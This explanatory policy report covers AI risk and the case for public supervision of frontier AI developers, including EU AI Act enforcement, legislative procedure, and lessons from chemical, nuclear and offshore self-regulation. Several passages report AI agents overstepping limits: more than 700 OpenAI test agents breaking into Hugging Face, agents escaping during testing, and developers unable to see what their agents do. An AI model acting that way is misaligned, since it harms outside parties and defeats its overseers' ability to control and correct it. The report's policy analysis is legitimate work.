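# Briefing legislators on AI risk and the case for public supervision of AI

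## What public supervision of AI means and how legislators come to act

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in almost any field and work through long tasks as "agents" with little human help. The most important ones for the cases that follow are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves which dangers to test a new model for, how much danger is too much, and whether they have met their own standard. This is self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and check their own safety rules, singly or together. It includes voluntary commitments, which are public promises, often made to a government, that no law enforces.

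Public supervision means that a public body with legal powers, accountable to elected politicians, oversees AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't fully meet this definition because, although it is part of the government, it tests models only with the companies' consent. An auditor hired by a developer doesn't meet it either, however thorough, because it isn't accountable to voters. People disagree about whether supervision would make AI safer or mostly slow it down, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a supervisor could do.

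People who brief legislators usually talk about misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse, the simplest, is when somebody uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or planning a biological attack. In an accident, the system fails although nobody means any harm, as when a model gives a confident wrong answer and people act on it. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. It is often discussed together with superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive fields, but smaller episodes have already happened. In July 2026, more than 700 OpenAI agents that the company was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as the Portuguese business newspaper ECO reports in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI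 e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

### The instruments of supervision

The table runs roughly from the weakest instrument to the strongest.

| Instrument | What it lets a public body learn or do |
|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Read which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, and what the developer will do if it finds them |
| Incident reporting | Learn of a serious safety failure from the developer, within a set time |
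| Whistleblower protection | Hear from employees what their employer has left out |
| Independent audit | Read a check of the developer's safety claims by a body that the developer does not control |
| Legal right of access to models | Test the model directly, whether or not the developer agrees |
| Licensing | Refuse permission before a developer trains or releases a model |
| Power to halt | Stop a training run or a release, or pull a model already on the market |

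The order is only approximate, since a regulator may learn more from one well-placed employee than from a limited audit. But the right of access makes a real difference, because without it the public body depends on what other people choose to write down or report. The European Union met this problem in May 2026, when it wanted to examine new models with strong hacking abilities but could not yet compel anyone to provide access. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said that OpenAI had offered access unprompted, while talks with Anthropic had not reached the point where he could speculate about it, according to the American broadcaster KFGO.

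Licensing requires a developer to get approval before going ahead. A power to halt lets the developer go ahead without approval, so officials must notice the danger and justify stepping in.

### Compute thresholds

A law also has to define whom it covers, and a phrase like "the most capable models" would be hard to apply in court. Legislators have therefore used compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest duties at 10^25 operations.

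A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the chunks of text it learns from). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations, which is 60% of the EU's line of 10^25. If the developer doubles the training text to 20 trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.2 × 10^25 and the stricter duties apply. Both totals are well below the line of 10^26 in California's 2025 law.

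Training compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts. However, it measures the effort that goes into a model rather than the danger the model poses. As methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with less compute, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers can be more capable than its own compute would suggest. The EU therefore treats its threshold as a presumption. A provider can argue that its model should not be treated as above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of users.

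### The European Union as a statutory supervisor

The EU's AI Act dates from June 2024. Its duties for "providers" of general-purpose models, roughly what this report calls developers, began on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces them, and the elected European Parliament can dismiss the Commission. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control among the risks in scope.

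Most of the weaker instruments are in place. According to the European Commission's guidelines, providers of the most advanced models send the AI Office their safety frameworks and reports on individual models and serious incidents. Providers' staff can use a confidential whistleblower channel. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says that providers of very capable models must also have outside experts test them.

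*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, also lets the Commission require a provider to supply documents and any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. If the answers are not enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot record what the evaluators do.

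The Commission may request safety measures under *Article 93* after an evaluation raises serious concern. It may also use the article to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that does not comply with these requests risks a fine. In urgent cases, the procedural rules also allow an interim order that keeps a model off the market, based on a finding that, at first sight, the provider has broken the law.

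The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Act has heavier penalties for some other violations. A company that sells an app for making fake nude images of real people faces a fine of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

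The EU has only limited use of the strongest instruments. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but they need no licence and do not have to wait for an answer. The EU can pull a model from the market, but Article 93 contains no express power to stop a training run.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" in a European Commission answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions fail. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, criticized this approach in July 2026, telling Tech Policy Press that Europe had met the first recorded autonomous intrusion with silence, days before the power to fine took effect.

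The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. On 26 August, Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, on the legal site Mondaq, gives the date as 29 August, which cannot be right if Borak had already reported the requests. It describes two sets of questions. One dealt with safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other, on copyright, went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq applies the figure of 30 to the copyright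 set alone, so the number of developers who had to answer on safety may be much smaller.

On the Act's wording, the requests were binding, though no provider has tested this in court. They were titled "Simple request for information", and elsewhere the Act lets a company decline to answer a "simple" request, though it risks a fine if it answers misleadingly. But as Mondaq describes it, that rule covers certain AI systems, meaning finished products. Article 91 has no such exception for general-purpose models, and Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request among the grounds for a fine.

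The tone hardened in September, when Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recall as a last resort. Cornelißen, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), notes that the Commission had not previously raised recall publicly in connection with actual incidents. The Commission can make little use of a right of access to models without secure facilities in which to test them itself, and it was still building these, according to the German trade site etailment in *EU-Kommission* (2026).

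In October, the question arose whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The agents had escaped during testing, and some lawyers hold that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the EU would not apply the rules to testing as such, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico notes in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that this broad reading could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. If the lawyers' narrower reading is right, the EU cannot use the Act to fine companies for failures during testing, which is when the best-known failures of 2026 took place.

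On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both had filed incident reports, as required, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said part of the problem was that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Deadlines for incident reports will not fix this.

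In November Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible next step, so some October press accounts of an EU "investigation" seem premature. A fine would require formal proceedings, preliminary findings and at least 21 days for the company to reply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still gathering information in late November, and that three civil society groups had sent EU leaders an open letter asking them to go further, up to fines and removal from the market. No fine, compulsory evaluation or recall had become public by early December 2026, but the powers were then only four months old, so this is weak evidence about whether the Commission will ever use them.

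### From concern to law in the US Congress

A supervisor of this kind needs a statute to give it authority. A briefing is a meeting, hearing or demonstration meant to inform legislators or their staff. A public stance is a recorded act, such as signing a statement, sponsoring a bill or voting, that shows colleagues and voters where a legislator stands. Both can happen without producing a statute, and no developer has to do anything differently until one takes effect.

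Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, which normally goes to a committee. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, largely decides whether the committee holds hearings or votes on it. Most bills never get past committee. Members introduce more than ten thousand bills in each two-year Congress, and a few hundred become law. Committees can also hold hearings without a bill, so senators can question executives when they have no legislation to vote on.

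A bill that survives committee needs a vote in the full chamber, and the majority's leaders control the timetable. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate. Both chambers must then pass the same text. Because so few bills get this far, sponsors often try to attach a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill. Any bill left unfinished when the Congress ends expires, and its supporters have to start again.

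After Congress passes a bill, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The president also appoints the people who will enforce the law. He can issue executive orders without Congress, but these mainly direct federal agencies, cannot by themselves create new fines for private companies, and last only until a president revokes them.

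State legislatures work much the same way, with a governor in the president's place. Federal law can override state law, a power called preemption, so Congress can remove states' supervision of AI as well as create its own.

### From concern to law at Westminster

In Britain, ministers are members of the House of Commons or the House of Lords, and their party usually has a majority in the Commons, so the government controls the legislative process from the beginning. A government bill starts when ministers decide to have it drafted and find room for it in their programme. The King reads out the programme's main items at the opening of each parliamentary session. MPs debate the bill's principle at second reading, a committee goes through the text line by line, and the Commons votes again before the bill goes through similar stages in the Lords. The King's assent is a formality that no monarch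 has refused since 1708. Government bills seldom fail, so the hard part is getting ministers to introduce one.

A backbench bill, formally a private member's bill, comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. In the Commons, these bills compete for time on thirteen Fridays in a normal session, and twenty MPs who win a ballot get priority. An opponent can keep talking until time runs out, unless at least 100 MPs vote to close the debate. A bill that would spend public money also needs a separate resolution, which only a minister can propose. A bill creating an AI regulator would almost certainly need one. Backbenchers can use such a bill to embarrass the government, and occasionally to persuade ministers to adopt the idea, but they cannot set up a regulator against the government's wishes while it holds its majority.

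Select committees are cross-party groups of backbenchers who examine a department or a subject. They choose their own inquiries, question ministers and company executives, and publish reports with recommendations. By convention, the government replies within two months. Ministers can reject every recommendation, and the committee cannot turn its report into a bill.

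## Why companies' own rules are said to need a public supervisor

Passing a law at Westminster or in Washington takes so much effort that its supporters have to explain why companies' own rules aren't enough. They usually argue that a dangerous AI system can harm people who have no dealings with the company that built it, and that the company knows much more about the system than those people do. They add that a company loses ground to its rivals if it slows down to be careful, and that it can withdraw a promise to be careful once keeping it becomes expensive. They also consider the amount of risk the public should bear a political question that only elected bodies can legitimately settle. They conclude that a public body answerable to those elected bodies should check the companies' work.

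Larsen (2023), then executive director of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote to the National AI Advisory Committee in October 2023 that some companies had voluntary standards but others would not adopt them. The standards might also be too weak, he argued, because companies had a financial incentive to keep building bigger models even when these posed severe risks. He wanted companies to need a licence before developing or deploying a new frontier model, and a regulator to have the power to pause dangerous projects in a national security emergency.

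### How well the premises hold up

The claim about harm to outsiders is fairly easy to defend. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test that Hugging Face was not running. But a company bears part of the cost of its accidents, because customers leave and victims sue. In the 1950s only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, so Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make aircraft safer. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, says that major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to 4 or 5 by 1991, although flights had increased at least tenfold. Boeing also worked closely with the federal aviation regulator, so commercial pressure doesn't explain all of the improvement. Such pressure also protects customers better than bystanders, because passengers can refuse to board a plane,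 whereas a hospital cannot refuse an attack by somebody else's AI agent.

Companies also mostly know more than the public, but as Virkkunen complained, they don't always know what their own agents are doing. When nobody has that knowledge, a public body can require the tests that would produce it. Leaving the assessment to the better-informed party has gone badly before. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged their exposure to a fall in house prices.

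A company that can withdraw a promise may still keep it, because breaking it in public would lose the company some trust. AI companies' record on this is mixed. Legislatures can also repeal laws, and officials can stop enforcing them. But a company's board can drop a promise in an afternoon, while repealing a law takes a recorded vote and, in Congress, has to get past the same obstacles that made the law hard to pass.

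The claim about legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide, whatever the results. Magne Ognedal, who directed Norway's petroleum safety regulator, told the oil-spill commission that the aim was to keep risk at "a level society is willing to accept". An engineer can estimate how likely an accident is, but has no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Still, an elected legislature that looks at the risks and decides to pass no law has also made a legitimate choice. American voters can't consent on behalf of people in other countries who might be harmed, and most legislatures leave the detailed decisions to unelected officials. So the claim supports giving elected politicians the last word, but it doesn't establish which powers they should create.

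### Two companies in a race

Numbers make the claim about competition easier to test. Suppose companies A and B are developing similar models, and each can either be cautious or race by cutting back on safety work. The table shows what each company gains.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

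If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being cautious. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were cautious. This can happen even if neither is reckless or badly run.

In both cases A gains exactly 1 by racing, so a law that penalises racing makes caution the better choice if the expected penalty is above 1. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the company. If that chance is 25%, the fine must exceed 4, which is the racing company's total payoff in its best case. At 50%, a fine above 2 is enough. Audits, incident reports and access to models all raise the chance of detection, so a regulator that has them can deter companies with smaller fines. With a 25% chance of detection,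 the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover amounts to an expected penalty of 0.75% of turnover, so a company that expected to gain more than that by racing would still race unless it feared a recall.

The example assumes that the companies compete only once. If they compete year after year, each might stay cautious for fear that the other would race from then on. With these numbers, that fear is enough to keep both cautious if each company values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. But each must be able to see what the other is doing, which is hard when safety work is done in private. And if a company expects this year's winner to stay ahead for good, it has little reason to worry about later years.

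If the companies agreed to be cautious and share the gains, that might end the race without protecting the public. US antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking such an agreement, but even if the companies managed it, they would still put their own interests first. Suppose a further precaution would reduce each company's gain by 0.5 and spare outsiders a loss of 5. The companies' combined gain would fall from 6 to 5, so they would leave the precaution out of their agreement, even though the companies and outsiders together would be better off by 4 with it.

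The law works less well if B is abroad and beyond its reach. Suppose the expected penalty is 1.5. B faces no penalty and races. A would get 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by racing too, so it stays cautious and gets 1, while B gets 4. Without the law, both would have raced and got 2, so the law leaves the company at home 1 worse off and its foreign rival 2 better off, and the rival still races.

Some people worry that regulation will help foreign rivals, and this worry becomes more serious the more powerful one expects AI to be. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Larsen responds by proposing to seek international agreement and to cut off uncooperative countries from advanced chips. The EU can also apply its rules to foreign companies that want to sell there.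 Neither chip restrictions nor market rules do much about a rival with its own chips and its own large market. But the worry applies mainly to measures that slow a company down a lot, such as licensing or a forced halt, because filing an incident report is unlikely to make anyone lose the lead.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Other industries have tried self-regulation for long enough that researchers can check the results. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body of the American chemical industry, set up the Responsible Care programme. The industry needed to improve its reputation. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

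Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to keep reducing their waste, but not by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members, but one of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had not expelled anyone for falling short by the time King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

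King and Lenox used the toxic release reports that American factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each factory was above or below that.

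Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 on. The difference was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared firms with one another, but not when they compared each firm with itself over time. The second test relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed an effect.

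The industry's total toxic emissions, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could honestly have reported large cuts and credited Responsible Care. The comparison with non-members makes that explanation doubtful. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mostly by turning public attention to the companies outside it.

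The study is good evidence that membership did not speed up pollution cuts, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms did, and the statistical models account for only a small part of the differences between firms. The study also did not examine accidents, which the codes covered too. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) revisited the question using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) count its result and King and Lenox's among findings that voluntary schemes can be counter-productive, but they also list studies that found such schemes quite effective.

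King and Lenox explain their result by opportunism. Heavy polluters could join to hide behind the programme's good name, then complete the paperwork without making the changes it called for. A shared code can make this easier, because outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from the rest when all have signed the same principles. The same could happen with AI companies that publish similar safety frameworks, and no public register of AI failures goes back far enough to repeat King and Lenox's test on them. The oil-spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favourably and credited pressure from executives of leading firms on those that fell behind. The emissions data suggest that any such pressure wasn't strong enough.

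The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

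### The nuclear operators' institute

The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Everyone in the industry understood that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to this shared danger. The book draws on well over one hundred interviews and remains the standard account of how INPO worked.

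INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members, some permanent inspectors and others on loan from the industry, but none from the company under inspection. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the site and a week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Its president used the grades in what one chief executive described to Rees as "management by embarrassment". Once a year, he gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades, and any whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

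The industry's mutual insurer also charged lower premiums for plants with good grades, and a company that left INPO would probably have lost its cover. INPO paid its staff at industry rates, so it could hire people who knew the plants as well as the operators did.

American nuclear plants did become safer and more reliable. Collective radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, report that plants produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. They think INPO was a major cause but also credit mergers that put plants under fewer and more experienced operators, and new pricing schemes that rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. All American operators belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members,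 as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care, and the evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed.

INPO also had a public regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed every plant, carried out its own inspections and could shut a plant down. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. From 1984, INPO's inspectors kept reporting problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, kept failing to fix them. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An INPO panel then criticized the company's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In a presentation, Ellis, who later headed INPO, described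 self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, disputes that INPO's influence depended on the threat of NRC action. He argues that INPO's inspectors were good because they were experienced plant operators, and that companies submitted to them because nuclear liability law had made the plants insure one another. The NRC, he thinks, mostly did paperwork. Insurance did give companies a reason to cooperate long before the NRC needed to step in. But Congress created that liability arrangement, and at Peach Bottom several years of inspections, letters and private meetings were not enough without a shutdown order.

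It would also be hard to copy INPO in AI. Nuclear utilities had regulated prices and hardly competed, so they could lend their best engineers to inspect each other's plants. Frontier developers compete fiercely and guard their methods. INPO depended on secrecy, too. When it sent its reports to the whole industry, its inspectors toned down their criticism, so it began sending each report only to the plant's owner. The inspectors then wrote more honestly, but people living near a plant couldn't read the reports.

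### Expertise and capture

Critics of public supervision say that officials don't know enough to do it. Offshore drilling shows what can go wrong when they don't. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US government had no meaningful rules for cementing a well or testing the cement. The cement that the contractor Halliburton prepared for the Deepwater Horizon well had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. For many of its safety rules, the government relied on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission investigating the disaster that these standards had sunk to a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet. Government pay makes the problem worse, because the few people who understand a new technology can earn more elsewhere.

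The usual reply is that governments can hire experts if they are willing to pay for them. The NRC has about 4,000 employees and an annual budget of around $1 billion, both roughly ten times INPO's. Aviation regulators make up for a shortage of experts by letting manufacturers' engineers approve some technical data on the government's behalf. This works only as long as those engineers put safety ahead of their employer.

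If they don't, the result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a rule comes to serve the industry it is meant to supervise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to expect it in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms have most of the resources. Officials who are aware of their own ignorance ask the experts, and most of the experts work for those firms. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) devoted a study to capture in AI governance, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*

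An industry can capture its regulator without paying bribes. Taylor and Wolak describe how Fannie Mae, a private company with government backing that bought and guaranteed home loans, found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives, gave money to groups that had wanted tighter rules, and paid famous economists to write that it posed no serious risk to taxpayers. It took on dangerous loans while under its regulator's supervision and shares much of the blame for the 2008 financial crisis. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has faced this accusation. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) reported that many observers thought the nuclear industry had captured the commission, and that major safety problems had been allowed to get worse.

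*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) broadens the objection. It notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. But AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and many others. They might use a central regulator to hold AI back, so the regulator could end up serving groups it was never set up to supervise.

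Supporters of supervision reply that self-regulation already gives the industry everything it could hope to gain from capturing a regulator, since companies write the rules and judge their own compliance. This reply is fair if the danger is weak rules, but less convincing if the danger is rules that protect incumbents, because a licence that only rich companies can afford keeps out competitors in a way that a voluntary code can't. Some safeguards against capture exist. The NRC must base its licensing decisions on evidence heard in public, its members may not discuss pending cases privately with the parties, and courts can review its decisions. Taylor and Wolak point out that these procedures are slow and expensive, which favours rich companies, but regulators can partly offset this by having the company pay the costs of outside groups that take part.

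### Rules that come too early

An honest, competent regulator may still write the wrong rules when nobody yet understands the technology. *Nuclear Power Regulation* recounts that early nuclear regulators could not calculate how safe a whole plant was, so they wrote detailed rules for its parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still relied mainly on detailed rules after better methods had become available.

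Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for waiting in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and think governments should first reduce their uncertainty and make society more resilient, so that an attack or accident does less damage. They argue that drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never come could make things worse. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because everything depends on one chokepoint, while resilience spreads the defences out. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take harsher and less effective steps.

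The LessWrong essay supports some of their policies but disputes their reasoning. It says that a gradual start doesn't show that AI's effects will stay ordinary. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't cover laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. The argument is also weak against incident reporting and audits, which would reduce the uncertainty that worries them. It does have force against licensing, since officials would have to decide in advance which models are too dangerous to build.

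Rules can also leave room for new knowledge. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a "safety case", in which the operator must show how it will manage the hazards of its own rig. The American Petroleum Institute resisted a similar rule in the United States for years, and the country adopted one only after Deepwater Horizon. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones. Rules are probably not the only reason for the gap, but it is hard to blame the companies alone, since many of them operated in both places.

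### Liability and private regulators

Some people who accept that companies need an outside check would leave it to the courts. If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would choose the right precautions itself, using knowledge no official has, and the government wouldn't need to predict anything. Oil companies respond to costs of this kind. In 1989 the Exxon tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and the company spent about $2.1 billion on the cleanup. In 1992 it introduced a strict safety system, and it later reported no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009.

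Courts act after the damage, and often long after. A jury awarded victims of the Exxon Valdez spill $5 billion in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court cut this to $507.5 million in 2008, nineteen years after the accident. Penalties didn't prevent further accidents at BP either. It paid a $290,000 fine over corroded pipes in the North Sea and more than $20 million over a 2006 pipeline leak in Alaska, and eleven men died on Deepwater Horizon in 2010. Those sums were small for BP, so larger ones might have worked better. But a large enough disaster could cause more damage than the company responsible could pay for, and then even unlimited liability wouldn't make the company weigh the full harm. Victims of an AI accident would also have to prove what the model did and why, and for that they would often need the logs and incident reports that a supervisor can demand.

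In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which develops the earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose to keep the government in charge but leave most of the work to private regulators. The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license several regulators, which could be companies or non-profits. Each AI company would have to buy supervision from one of them and follow its rules. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the government checked that all of them delivered the required result. These regulators could pay industry salaries, attract investment and change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute. California has since passed laws on private auditors for AI, a related idea.

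The weakness of private regulation is that the companies choose which regulator supervises them. A regulator that finds too many problems may lose customers to one that finds fewer, unless the government rewards vigilance. *Both eyes open* (2023) models how the incentives that governments set for private regulators affect safety, and examines whether new regulators could survive without AI companies buying them up. Hadfield and Clark's answer to the risk of lax regulation is that a regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its licence. Officials can count an airline's crashes or a bank's bad loans, but with a rare catastrophe there may be nothing to count until it happens. The government would therefore need its own staff to test the models and tell a careful regulator from a lax one.

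## What AI companies promised governments and what they did

Governments have so far relied mostly on companies' promises. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to "red-team" their models before release, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, such as copying themselves. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish what each model could and couldn't do. The remaining commitments covered labelling AI-made sound and images, research on risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

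The White House set up no monitoring of these commitments, and the text never specified how much testing was enough. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so companies had promised nothing about new models at or below that level.

### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text. One question is whether the company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. Two researchers separately reviewed what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

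OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. Only five companies got the point for publishing safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let a federal institute test their models.

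The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The figures differ because the text lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, among those with no points, while the results table gives it all three. The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They averaged 92% on labelling AI-made content, but many got those points automatically because they make no sound or images.

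A zero in this study means that a company published no adequate evidence, not that it broke a promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a full description of a company's security would help thieves. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

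The study cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' trade body, scored 74% on average, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum's membership looks better than that of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which attracted the heavier polluters, but the gap in scores may only show that large developers publish more.

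The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks outside experts to grade companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The grades depend on the experts' judgement and the institute isn't neutral, but Anthropic and OpenAI also came top in Wang and colleagues' count.

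### From Bletchley to Seoul

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

A month later, at the next summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf made a more demanding promise. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France and to set thresholds above which a risk was intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit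 2024* (2024).

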